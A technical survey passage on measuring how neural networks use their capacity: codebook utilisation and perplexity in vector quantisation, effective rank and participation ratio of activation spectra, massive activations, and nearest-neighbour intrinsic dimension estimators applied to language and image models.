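The short-video recommendation system in *Decoupled Residual Quantization for Robust Semantic IDs in Recommendation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows what the different statistics add. It converts a vector of 256 numbers describing each video into three symbols, each from a codebook of 4,096 entries. The first codebook quantises the vector, and each of the other two quantises the error left by the one before it. RQ-VAE is the standard model of this kind, and RQP-VAE adds smoother codebook updates and revives dead entries.

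| Model and codebook | Active entries | Perplexity | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| RQ-VAE, first | 512 | 481 | 0.90 |
| RQP-VAE, first | 4,096 | 3,872 | 0.18 |
| RQ-VAE, third | 3,377 | 2,816 | 0.45 |
| RQP-VAE, third | 4,096 | 3,693 | 0.24 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when all entries are equally common to nearly 1 when a few account for nearly all occurrences. Most of the 0.90 for RQ-VAE's first codebook comes from entries that never occur. With seven eighths of the codebook unused, the coefficient would be 0.875 even if the other 512 entries were equally common. Among those 512 alone, it is about 0.19, almost the same as RQP-VAE's 0.18 over all its entries. Perplexity also indicates similar evenness, at 94–95% of the active count in both models. RQ-VAE therefore uses far fewer entries in its first codebook than RQP-VAE does, but uses them about as evenly.

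The collapse also affects the combined code less than it affects the first codebook. RQ-VAE produced 385,551 distinct three-symbol codes, while DRQ-VAE, a model from the same comparison that used all 4,096 entries of its first codebook, produced 462,660. DRQ-VAE had eight times as many active entries at the first level but only 20% more distinct codes, because the later codebooks separated many of the videos that shared a first symbol.

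Fuller codebook use also did not lead to better retrieval. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the vectors from the codes and used them to search for related videos. Among the top 20 results, RQP-VAE retained 66% of the original vectors' hit rate. DRQ-VAE retained 99.99%, although it used only 3,464 entries of its third codebook, with a perplexity of 2,131. Wang and colleagues present these results as a case study on one proprietary dataset.

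### One image, one dataset, one sample

A dataset can use every entry of a codebook even when some inputs use very few. Morita (2026), in *Pushing Toward the Simplex Vertices*, tested the SimVQ method with a codebook of about 8,200 entries and 4,096 positions per image. SimVQ used every entry over the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Yet more than 5% of the images used 1% of the entries or fewer, or at most about 80 distinct entries across 4,096 positions. Mixed units in variational autoencoders, which are active for some inputs and passive for others, produce the same gap between the dataset-wide count and the per-input count.

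The number of positions in an image also limits the per-image rate. An image with 256 positions can use at most 1.6% of a codebook of 16,384 entries, so a low rate may reflect only the size of the grid. Batches of images have a higher limit because they contain more positions. *DiVeQ* (2025) reports utilisation per training epoch but perplexity per batch, so the two figures cover different sets of code selections.

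Small samples miss rare entries. If the choices are independent, an entry with probability p is absent from N codes with probability (1 − p)^N, and the expected utilisation rate is

E[U] = 1 − (1/K) Σ (1 − p_k)^N

In the second codebook in the ten-entry table, nine entries each have a probability of 0.0002. A sample of 1,000 codes would contain fewer than two of those nine on average, so the expected utilisation is 26%. It rises to 88% with 10,000 codes and to almost 100% with 50,000. The perplexity stays close to 1 at every sample size because the rare entries add little to the entropy.

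A small sample misses many of the used entries in a large codebook, even when all entries are equally common. With 16,384 such entries, 64 images of 256 positions yield as many codes as there are entries, but these codes would cover only 63% of the codebook. Covering 99% would take about 75,000 codes, or nearly 300 images. Real images would need more, because neighbouring positions often look alike and their codes are not independent. A small sample also makes perplexity too low, because N codes cannot have a perplexity above N. Fang and colleagues therefore define full utilisation as a limit that the rate approaches as the sample grows.

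A very large sample can instead make the count too high, because a single stray choice is enough for an entry to count as used. To find dead entries in a codebook for event logs, *DES-JEPA* (Math, Forstenhäusler and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) keeps a running average of each entry's share of the choices and flags entries that stay below a set fraction of the even share, which is 1/K for K entries. One stray choice barely changes the average. The method gives a more sensible definition of use, but it needs a threshold, which a discrete code seemed to avoid.

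The count also depends on the data, and a narrower set of images does not always use fewer entries. Fang and colleagues took models trained on ImageNet and ran them on photographs of faces. Utilisation fell from 2.5% to 1.7% with the plain method but rose from 22% to 33% with another method, Online VQ.

### Meaning and accuracy

A model can use most of a codebook's entries without each entry having a distinct meaning. The codebook of Math and colleagues has 768 entries and a perplexity of about 500. They tested it on six families of synthetic event sequences, with up to 300 event types, and each family used between 601 and 716 entries. But they could recover an event's type from its code alone only 2.5–12.7% of the time, because many event types share codes.

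A codebook with higher utilisation can have less meaningful entries. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses a codebook to sort a language model's activations into concepts. It reports that a codebook of 50 entries was highly utilised but forced several concepts to share an entry. The preferred size was 400 entries, with a perplexity of only 139. Codebooks of 800 or 1,200 entries left many unused and risked fragmenting concepts.

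Full utilisation does not guarantee a low quantisation error either. Fang and colleagues gave several methods identical encoder outputs and 4,096 entries each. A method that updates entries by a moving average used 99.9% of its entries, with a perplexity of 1,807 and an error of 0.321. The plain method used 38.2%, with a perplexity of 1,300, but its error was slightly lower, at 0.305.

A simpler experiment in two dimensions shows how this can happen. When Fang and colleagues placed the entries in a small disk at the centre of a larger disk of encoder outputs, 93.3% of the entries were used, but the error was 0.36 because outputs near the edge had no entry close by. When they spread the entries over a disk larger than that of the outputs, utilisation fell to 45.3% because the outer entries were unused. The error also fell, to 0.08, because every output had an entry nearby.

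Training directly for high perplexity can produce an even worse mismatch. One method in Morita's comparison gives the decoder a weighted blend of entries during training and a single entry afterwards. Its objective also rewards high perplexity in the average blending weights. With 1,024 entries, this method used all of them and had a reconstruction error of 0.250, while plain quantisation used 4.5% of them and had an error of 0.108. The average weights can be even because different positions select different entries, or because every position blends nearly all of them. Morita found the second pattern, with a blend perplexity above 910 at a quarter of positions. Replacing these blends with single entries after training therefore gave the decoder very different vectors.

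Comparisons of image quality also suggest that using more of a codebook does not guarantee better results. Lu and colleagues scored reconstructed faces by how far their statistics were from those of the originals, so lower scores are better. Two methods that used all 64 entries of a small codebook scored 23 and 159, and one that used 66% scored 24. *DiVeQ* therefore treats utilisation and perplexity only as checks that training is running as expected.

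Experiments with resets suggest that leaving entries unused can still do harm. Reyhanian and Wiskott periodically moved rarely chosen entries to the locations of recent encoder outputs. Perplexity rose and reconstruction improved in both architectures they tested. Moving an entry closer to the outputs can reduce the error directly, so wider use may not explain all of the improvement. The experiment does show that the idle entries were capacity the network could have used. Yet deleting them after training would not have changed the network's outputs on the same data, because the decoder never received them.

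## Measuring the spread of activations across directions

Researchers can count the latent units or codebook entries in use because each is a separate item. An ordinary hidden layer has no such items, and the variances of its directions often shrink gradually, with no gap between used and unused directions. Researchers usually summarize the eigenvalues of the activation covariance Σ as one number. For some sets of eigenvalues, that number ranges from 1 to more than 2,000, depending on the formula.

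### From codes to a single number

The researcher runs the network on task data, stores the codes as the rows of a matrix with N rows and d columns, and subtracts each column's mean. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix Σ are λ_k = s_k²/N, where s₁ to s_d are the singular values of the centred matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the codes along one direction, so each singular value is proportional to the standard deviation along that direction.

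The simplest summary is the number of components that together hold a set share of the variance, usually 90% or 99%. The participation ratio has no adjustable threshold:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

Nor does the effective rank, which applies the perplexity formula for codebooks to a spectrum:

erank = exp(−(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_d log p_d))

Here p_k is the k-th value divided by the sum of all the values. If m directions have equal variance and the rest have none, both formulas give m. Uneven variances lower both results, and the participation ratio falls further because squaring gives more weight to the largest eigenvalues.

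Researchers calculate the shares p_k in two ways. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) uses the eigenvalues, while *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses the singular values. Both cite the same 2007 paper for the definition. The singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, and taking square roots makes the shares more even, so the singular-value version never gives a lower count.

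The table shows each summary for two spectra. The first is from the four-coordinate network, with variances 100, 1, 0.04 and 0. The second is from a hypothetical 4,096-dimensional layer in which one direction has 97% of the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally.

| Summary | Four-coordinate network | Hypothetical layer, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Components for 90% of the variance | 1 | 1 |
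| Components for 99% of the variance | 2 | 2,731 |
| Participation ratio | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Effective rank from eigenvalues | 1.06 | 1.47 |
| Effective rank from singular values | 1.48 | 2,756 |

In the hypothetical layer, each of the thousands of minor directions has less than 0.001% of the variance, but their standard deviations add up to about eleven times that of the main direction. An effective rank is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states the convention used. No convention corrects for z₁, the unread coordinate that dominates every summary of the four-coordinate network.

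### Collapse in image encoders

An early practical use of these measures was in image encoders trained without labels. In contrastive learning, the encoder receives two altered copies of each image. Training pulls the codes of the two copies together and pushes the codes of different images apart. One might expect this pushing to spread the codes over every available dimension.

Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, found that it does not. They trained SimCLR, a standard contrastive model, on ImageNet and computed the covariance matrix of its 128-dimensional embeddings on the validation images. A number of the matrix's singular values had dropped to zero, so the embeddings filled only a subspace. This is dimensional collapse. (The singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, so the ones that vanished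 here are variances.)

Jing and colleagues derived two causes of collapse by analysing linear networks. With a single layer of weights W, training changes the weights at the rate WX, where X is a weighted covariance of the differences between images minus a weighted covariance of the differences between altered copies of one image. If the alterations vary more than the images do along some direction, X is negative there and the weights for that direction shrink towards zero. With two layers, collapse can happen even if X is positive in every direction. Each layer's weight for a direction grows in proportion to its own size times the square of the other layer's weight, so weights that start small grow much more slowly than the rest.

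In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) tested whether the rank of an encoder's embeddings could predict how useful the encoder would be. Such a prediction would help engineers choose training settings when they have no labelled images to test on. They computed the singular-value effective rank from 25,600 images and compared it with the accuracy of classifiers trained on the encoder's output, across 110 models, five training methods and 11 datasets. They measured the rank at the output of a projector, a small network that sits on top of the encoder only during training, so they used the spread at one layer to predict the usefulness of another.

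Among models trained with the same method, accuracy generally rose with effective rank. Garrido and colleagues describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good accuracy. On a dataset of car photographs, for example, the best model trained with one method did not have the highest rank. A few models with full rank were degenerate. They advise using effective rank only to compare runs of the same method, because other things also affect accuracy.

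Work from 2026 still uses effective rank mainly to compare training runs. In *IConE*, Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026) trained encoders on medical images in batches of 1 to 64, because a single three-dimensional scan can fill a graphics processor's memory. Effective rank correlated strongly with accuracy on the three-dimensional scans. However, the comparison mixes training methods, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between the methods.

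De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, tracked effective rank across more than 800 configurations of a model that predicts the code of one view of its input from the code of another. For a linear version, they derived the ratio of the force that makes each direction grow to the force that makes it decay. Directions with a ratio above 1 escape collapse, and the number of these directions limits the rank that can emerge. Either convention works for comparisons like these if it stays fixed, but the choice matters more when the number describes a single model.

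### Attention outputs and the residual stream

Each transformer layer adds two outputs to the residual stream, one from attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and one from a feed-forward network. Wang and colleagues compared the spread of these two outputs and of the residual stream itself in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where each vector has 4,096 coordinates. They collected 10 million vectors of each kind from general text, centred them, and discarded those whose norms were more than five standard deviations from the mean.

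The effective rank was about 60% of the nominal dimension for attention outputs and about 90% for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. The gap persisted across layers and datasets, and in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 models.

To find its origin, Wang and colleagues split the attention output into two factors. Attention consists of many heads, and a matrix W_O maps their combined output Z into the residual stream, so the attention output is ZW_O. For a direction e of length 1, let v = W_O e. Then

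variance of the output along e = (variance of Z along v/‖v‖) × ‖v‖²

The first factor comes from the attention heads and the second from the output matrix W_O. The spectrum follows the heads among the largest components. Its decline among the smallest comes mainly from W_O, which shrinks some directions much more than others. Wang and colleagues suggest that the heads write into overlapping subspaces, so together they span fewer dimensions than the sum of their individual dimensions.

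They also measured how many components the model's predictions depend on. They removed one kind of vector entirely, recorded the rise in the model's loss, and restored the components from largest to smallest. Reversing 99% of that rise took 39.1% of the dimensions for attention outputs, 95.3% for feed-forward outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream. Attention outputs again have the lowest percentage, but effective rank overstates the number of dimensions needed for them and understates it for the residual stream. The percentages also have different baselines, because removing one layer's attention output leaves earlier results in the residual stream, whereas removing the residual stream erases everything computed so far.

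Training a sparse dictionary normally starts its features in random directions. Because attention outputs have low rank, many of these directions point largely outside the used subspace, and a large share of the features never become active, or are "dead". Wang and colleagues instead started the features inside the leading subspace. Together with a different optimiser, this cut the share of dead features from 87% to below 1% in a dictionary of one million features. Choosing the starting subspace only requires knowing which directions have little variance, not their exact number.

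### Much smaller counts in other studies

Other recent measurements suggest that language models use far fewer directions. In *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) studied six models with roughly 5,000 dimensions each, using 200 prompts for each of six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Each prompt contained five worked examples and one question in a fixed template. They collected the residual stream at every token and layer, scaled each vector to length 1 and centred the columns of the resulting matrix. The first 30 principal components accounted for 40–90% of the variance, depending on the model and task.

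Guda studied 18 models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters and nominal dimensions from 2,880 to 8,192, to test whether wider models use more directions. Guda took the residual-stream vectors at the last token of each prompt, removed the direction that corresponds to the predicted next token, and split the rest into two leading groups of principal components and a large remainder.

Across the ten instruction-tuned models, the first group's participation ratio averaged 4.0 on 224 prompts with one-word answers and 13.6 on 96 open-ended prompts. The ratio did not rise significantly with model width on either set. For example, Llama models with 4,096 and 8,192 dimensions both had a ratio of 4.0 on the first set. The remainder spans thousands of dimensions in every model, but its participation ratio was only 33 to 65 and also did not grow with width.

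These results appear to contradict those of Wang and colleagues. If the residual stream's effective rank is about 90% of the nominal dimension in both narrow and wide models, the number of directions must grow with width. But Guda's 224 prompts could not have revealed thousands of directions in any model, because with one vector per prompt they span at most 223 dimensions after centring. They were also only 14 questions, each in 16 variants. Guda concludes that the prompts determine the dimension near the prediction. The finding is therefore good evidence that wider models do not spread a small, fixed set of prompts over more directions, but it is little evidence of how many directions they use on text in general.

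### Why the figures differ

The studies differ in almost every choice that precedes the final formula.

| Study | Codes | Preparation | Result for the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 10 million vectors from general text, middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B | centred, extreme norms removed | effective rank about 90% of d |
| Delisle and Tan | about 10,000 tokens of encyclopedia text, next layer of the same model | centred | 97% of the variance in one component |
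| Lee and Vijayan | all tokens of templated prompts, six models | scaled to length 1, centred | 40–90% of the variance in 30 components |
| Guda | last token of 96 or 224 prompts, ten models | predicted-token direction removed, centred | average participation ratio of 4.0 or 13.6 in the leading group |

The first two rows describe neighbouring layers of the same model, but the estimates differ from thousands of directions to just one. Much of this gap comes from the formula used. In the hypothetical layer above, one direction also has 97% of the variance, but the singular-value effective rank is still 67% of the nominal dimension. Removing vectors with extreme norms probably explains much of the rest, because Llama's dominant component comes almost entirely from the first position in each text, where the vectors are unusually long.

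Outside that component, the variance is widely spread. Delisle and Tan found that the next 64 components of Llama-3.1-8B captured only 31% of the remaining variance, less than the lowest figure Lee and Vijayan report for 30 components. Lee and Vijayan's templated prompts probably explain part of the difference. Every prompt contains the same question and answer markers, and markers, questions and answers form separate clusters, so some of the variance in the leading components reflects the type of token.

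Scaling every vector to length 1 can also change a spectrum greatly. Suppose that 1% of the codes have length 100 and all point in one direction, while the others have length 1 and spread evenly over many other directions. After centring, that one direction has 99% of the variance. If the codes are scaled first, that direction's share falls to 1%.

If the codes are not centred, their mean counts as spread. Suppose that z₄ always equals 100 in the four-coordinate network. Its variance is still zero, so centring removes it from the analysis. Without centring, it accounts for 99% of the codes' average squared length and looks like the main direction. The *RankMe* formula doesn't include centring, so a large mean can affect its result in this way.

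### Outlier coordinates and massive activations

Real language models contain coordinates much like that constant z₄. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, which have 768 coordinates each. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate had an average value of 180, while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. By these figures, that coordinate accounts for almost 99% of the codes' average squared length.

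Such "rogue dimensions" also dominate cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two codes point the same way. In the layer before XLNet's last, one coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel then set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the models' predicted words changed. The coordinates that dominated similarity did not dominate the predictions in the same way.

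They recommend standardising the codes, which means centring each coordinate and dividing it by its standard deviation. This keeps a single coordinate from dominating, but it also enlarges coordinates that hardly vary. In the four-coordinate network, standardising the three coordinates that vary would raise the participation ratio from 1.02 to 3. z₃, which has a variance of 0.04, would then count as much as z₁.

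Massive activations are extreme values that occur at only a few token positions, so they are more localised. They accounted for most of the dominant components in Delisle and Tan's study. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the first component held 99.7% of the variance at layer 7. That share fell to 2.9% when Delisle and Tan dropped vectors longer than five times the median length, which made up 0.8% of the total. At layer 30, the same cutoff reduced the share from 75% to 8%, but a cutoff of twenty times the median removed no vectors. The choice of outlier threshold can affect the measured spread as much as the choice of rank formula.

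Excluding the first position of each text is not a reliable substitute. In GPT-2, it reduces the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 4%, but in Pythia-160M it only reduces it from 92% to 88%. In Llama-3.1-8B, it works only if the text begins with the model's usual start marker. Without the marker, the first component still accounts for 91% of the variance. The large values apparently also occur at other positions.

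The dominant component contains little information about the text. In Pythia-1.4B, it correlates almost perfectly with the length of the code. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on that model's activations, averaged over tokens, for four text-classification tasks. The average accuracy was 83.9% both with the full activations and with the dominant component removed. With only that component, it was 38.7%, slightly above the roughly 35% expected from guessing. Deleting the component does raise the model's loss, so the model may still need it.

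Image models have massive activations too. In DINOv2-base, an image encoder, the first component held 96% of the variance across image patches, but only 4% in a version trained with registers, which are extra tokens where the model can store intermediate results. A small change in architecture can therefore make the patches appear to use many more directions.

### How the spread changes from layer to layer

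Delisle and Tan also followed the first component through Pythia-160M, a small language model with 768 dimensions and 12 layers, using 65,705 activations from 88 articles.

| Place in the network | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 5% |
| Layer 0 | 10% |
| Layer 1 | 21% |
| Layer 2 | 59% |
| Layer 4 | 93% |
| Layer 9 | 78% |
| Layer 10 | 45% |
| Layer 11 | 64% |
| After the final normalisation | 6% |

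In untrained copies of the model, the share was between 3.7% and 5.1% everywhere, so the dominant component is a product of training.

These shares of the variance limit the participation ratio, which equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. At layer 4, one component has 93% of the variance, which keeps the ratio below 1.16. After the final normalisation, the first component has 6.0% and every other component has at most 2.2%, so the ratio must be above 41. On the same text, the model therefore appears to use about one direction at layer 4 and dozens after the final normalisation.

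The drop at the end probably occurs because normalisation brings all the vectors to a similar length, so the massive ones no longer outweigh the others. Inside the network, the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer also receive the residual stream only after normalisation, but Delisle and Tan measured it before that step. Their raw spectrum therefore describes what the residual stream contains, and a spectrum computed after normalisation would be closer to what the next computation receives.

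### Pooled data and single texts

A spectrum also depends on whether the researcher pools many texts or analyses each one separately. If every text has its own mean code and its own covariance matrix, then

pooled Σ = average covariance within texts + covariance of the text means

with longer texts counting for more in both terms. Pooling can push the estimate in either direction. Suppose there are ten kinds of text with the same mean, and each kind varies equally along five directions of its own. The participation ratio is 5 for a single text and 50 for the pool. Now suppose instead that all texts vary along the same 50 directions with variance 1, and that their means differ along one further direction with variance 450. The ratio is 50 for a single text and only 1.2 for the pool.

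Text length affects the measured spread even when the model and layer stay the same. At layer 6 of Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that the first component accounted for 88% of the variance when the model was given 128 tokens at a time, 67% with 512 tokens and 33% with 2,049. The ratio of the first component's variance to that of all the others combined was 7.1, 2.0 and 0.49, falling roughly fourfold with each fourfold increase in length. This would happen if each text produced the same number of massive activations regardless of its length.

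Whether to pool the covariance across texts depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants one smaller subspace for a whole task needs the pooled covariance, because the subspace must capture variation both between and within texts. A researcher studying how a model handles one problem needs the covariance from that problem alone. For example, Masoomi and colleagues could compare dimension with difficulty only because they measured each mathematics problem separately.

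## Estimating the dimension of curved sets of activations

Spectra count flat directions, so they overstate the number of variables behind a set of codes that curves. A closed curve shows how large the gap can be. Let an angle t run from 0 to 2π, and let each code have 100 coordinates:

z(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t)

If all angles are equally common, every coordinate has variance ½ and no two are correlated. The participation ratio and the effective rank are both exactly 100, and no lower-dimensional subspace contains the curve. But the angle alone determines the code, so the intrinsic dimension is one.

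In language models, too, the intrinsic dimension is well below the linear dimension. In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) treated the codes of all the tokens in one text as a set of points. The intrinsic dimension was typically about 10, ranging from around 8 for scientific writing to 10.5 for fiction. They estimated the linear dimension indirectly, at about 60, by finding the number of principal components whose share of the variance most closely tracked the intrinsic dimension from text to text.

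### From neighbour distances to a dimension

A short piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight, and a small patch of a smooth surface is nearly flat. The dimension can therefore be estimated from how quickly the number of points in a small neighbourhood grows with its radius. Doubling the radius multiplies the number of points by about 2 on a curve, 4 on a surface and 2^d in d dimensions.

TwoNN, the estimator that Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Let μ = r₂/r₁, and assume that the density of points is constant out to r₂. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. For μ to exceed some value x, it must lie in the smaller ball of radius r₂/x, which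 has a fraction x^(−d) of the volume. So

P(μ > x) = x^(−d)

This is a power law whose exponent is the dimension. The density has cancelled out, so crowded and sparse regions can contribute to the same estimate. Taking logarithms gives P(ln μ > y) = e^(−dy), an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. Setting the average of ln μ over N points equal to 1/d gives the estimate

d ≈ N / (ln μ₁ + … + ln μ_N)

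Here is the calculation for two invented sets of five ratios.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios μ | 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7, 2.6 | 1.01, 1.02, 1.03, 1.05, 1.10 |
| Sum of ln μ | 2.10 | 0.203 |
| N / sum | 2.4 | 24.6 |
| (N − 1) / sum | 1.9 | 19.7 |

The last row uses a correction from *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021), which removes the bias of the simple formula. Facco and colleagues instead fitted a straight line to the distribution of ln μ, after discarding the 10% of points with the largest ratios. Five points are far too few in practice, since the standard error is roughly d/√N. With 10,000 points, it is about 1% of d if the assumptions hold.

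High dimensions are harder to measure because the ratios get closer to 1. The median ratio in d dimensions is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for two dimensions, 1.035 for 20 and 1.007 for 100. Small departures from constant density then have a large effect on the estimates, which are usually too low.

One newer estimator, from *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2026), uses the same ratios but averages −ln(ln μ), which approaches ln d + 0.577 as the sample grows. The paper proves this for any smooth curved set on which the density stays between two positive bounds. Without the paper's correction for small samples, the first set of ratios gives a dimension of 1.8. Older estimators also converge to the true dimension, so the choice of estimator matters mainly for finite samples.

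### The size of the neighbourhood

TwoNN uses ratios of distances, so multiplying all the coordinates by the same number does not affect the estimate. But Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) point out in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* that multiplying just one coordinate can make a set with many dimensions appear to have only one.

Suppose 10,000 codes are spread throughout a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and a layer multiplies the first coordinate by a million. When sorted, the values of that coordinate are now about 100 apart on average, while the other nine coordinates together add a distance of at most 3 between any two codes. A code's nearest neighbours are therefore almost always those with the closest first coordinates, so the estimated dimension is about 1. The set still has ten dimensions, but detecting the other nine would take a far denser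 sample.

Noise has the opposite effect. It moves each code slightly in every direction, and in a dense sample the nearest neighbours are so close that these movements dominate the distances between them. Facco and colleagues therefore repeat the estimate on smaller random subsamples, whose points are farther apart, and look for a range of sizes over which the estimate stays constant. For 1,032 images of handwritten 2s with 784 pixels each, they found a plateau at a dimension of 13.4 for subsamples of 300 to 500 images, while the full set gave a higher estimate.

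Gride, Denti and colleagues' method, avoids discarding data through subsampling. It keeps every point and compares the distances to more distant neighbours, usually those at ranks k/2 and k, where k is the neighbourhood size. With k = 2 it is the same as TwoNN. Let r_k be the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour, and d the dimension. The ball of radius r_{k/2} around the point then fills a fraction (r_{k/2} / r_k)^d of the volume of the ball of radius r_k. If the density is constant, this fraction follows a known distribution centred near one half for large k. Gride chooses the d that makes the observed ratios most likely. For large k, this estimate is close to ln 2 divided by the average of ln(r_k / r_{k/2}).

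For 10,000 codes at random angles on the closed curve, the estimated dimension is about 1 with k = 2 but about 21 with k = 512. A neighbourhood of 512 codes extends past several bends, into a region where most codes are nearly the same distance from the starting point. A larger neighbourhood reduces the influence of noise but is less likely to be flat and evenly filled. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) addresses this trade-off by choosing a separate neighbourhood size for each point.

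### Profiles across layers

Researchers have used these estimators mostly to follow the dimension from layer to layer. In image classifiers, Ansuini and colleagues (2019) found that it rose and then fell to between 13 and 24 at the output. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) found an early peak in larger networks too. In three sizes of ESM-2, a model of protein sequences, the estimate peaked at about 20, 25 and 32, fell to between 5 and 7 for much of the network, and rose again near the end. In three sizes of an image generator, it peaked at 25, 28 and 32, then fell to about 22. The activations just after the first peak carried the most information about the type of protein or image.

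Language models have a similar high-dimensional phase in their middle layers. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer. They took the activation vector of the last token in each of 10,000 short sequences, repeated this on several samples of text, and chose k by eye where the estimate plateaued. The estimated dimensions were in the tens at most. In four of the models, the phase began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20.

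When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, the estimated dimension stayed low across all layers. In the one model whose training they could follow, the peak developed during training. Both results are good evidence that the peak reflects learned processing of language and not just the architecture. The peak also appeared at roughly the layers where classifiers began to recover syntactic and semantic properties from the codes.

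The largest survey, *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025), covers 28 language models with nominal dimensions from 768 to 4,096. Its estimates for multiple-choice questions and simple synthetic tasks mostly fell between 5 and 37, regardless of the models' size. The rise and fall of the estimates across layers was clear in the outputs of the feed-forward networks but more gradual in the residual stream. A lower dimension at the last layer correlated with higher accuracy in some comparisons, but not when only models that beat the baseline were included.

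These figures are far below the effective rank that Wang and colleagues found for the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, which was about 90% of 4,096. Curvature can explain part of the gap, but the data also differ, and neighbour-based estimators greatly underestimate the dimension when it is high. Massive activations affect these estimators less than they affect spectra, because an ordinary code's nearest neighbours are other ordinary codes.

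### Why a layer cannot add dimensions

The rise in these profiles conflicts with a mathematical result. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) point out that nearly all the standard parts of a network are Lipschitz, meaning they stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. A Lipschitz map can flatten a surface into a curve but cannot spread a curve into a surface, so the true dimension can only fall or stay the same from layer to layer. For language models it is zero from the start, because finite sequences of tokens produce only isolated points. The estimates therefore cannot be tracking the true dimension, even with a constant error added.

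Schulte and Rügamer studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B to look for another explanation. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards 1 and raised the estimates. The profiles of the estimates across layers also closely resembled those of the entropy used to compute the effective rank. A rising estimate may therefore mean that the variance is spreading over more linear directions.

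Their theorem applies in the limit as distances shrink to zero, whereas an estimate from 10,000 codes depends on the spacing of those codes. Facco and colleagues wanted an estimate at this finite scale, which counts the "soft" directions, along which the data vary appreciably. On this reading, a layer can legitimately raise the estimate. If it shrinks the stretched coordinate in the ten-dimensional example back to its original size, the estimate rises from 1 towards 10, even though the set has ten dimensions throughout. A layer profile can therefore track changes in the spacing of the codes, but a rise is not evidence that a layer has created new independent variables.

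### Single tokens and whole vocabularies

One estimate for a whole layer can hide large differences between regions. *Less is More* (2025) measures the dimension around individual tokens. It finds the 128 nearest neighbours of each of 60,000 token codes and runs TwoNN within each group. The estimates varied widely between tokens. Training the language model RoBERTa further on a set of dialogues lowered the average estimate by 1.19 standard deviations on held-out dialogues, but by only about 0.1 on encyclopedia articles and online comments. Local dimension can therefore show which data a model has adapted to.

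Even a local estimate depends on which codes are neighbours. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, demonstrate this with text samples that each end in a chosen noun. They kept the number of samples at N = 10,000 and varied the number of different nouns, n, from 1 to 10,000, so each noun had m = N/n samples. Codes of the same word tend to cluster. If k is smaller than m, all the neighbours can be the same noun in other contexts, and the estimate describes how context changes the code of one word. Once k/2 reaches m, both of the neighbours that Gride compares must be other nouns, and the estimate describes the vocabulary.

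The switch should therefore begin at n = N/k, which is about 78 nouns for k = 128. In Qwen3-8B, the curves for six neighbourhood sizes from 16 to 512 nearly coincided when the researchers plotted them against k/m, and all rose where the formula predicted. Fewer nouns give a higher dimension in the local regime but a lower one in the global regime, on the other side of the switch.

Differences in how often words repeat in the samples can reverse a comparison between two dimension estimates. In ordinary text, nouns seemed to have a much higher dimension than prepositions, but the samples contained over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 different prepositions. With k = 128, most of a noun's neighbours had to be different nouns, while all of a common preposition's neighbours could be other occurrences of the same word. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each type with 400 samples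 per word, prepositions had the higher dimension. Comparing two estimates therefore requires samples with similar numbers of repetitions per word, as well as a plateau over k.

### A count without directions

Intrinsic dimension is a count, so it does not identify a subspace to keep or inspect. Rotating all the codes preserves the distances between them, so the estimate stays the same. For example, a circle has the same dimension in the plane of z₁ and z₂ as in the plane of z₃ and z₄. Fitting principal components within a small neighbourhood does give directions, but they apply only in that neighbourhood. On the closed curve with 100 coordinates, the local direction changes along the curve, and together these directions span all 100 dimensions. Keeping a single direction because the intrinsic dimension is one would discard 99% of the variance.

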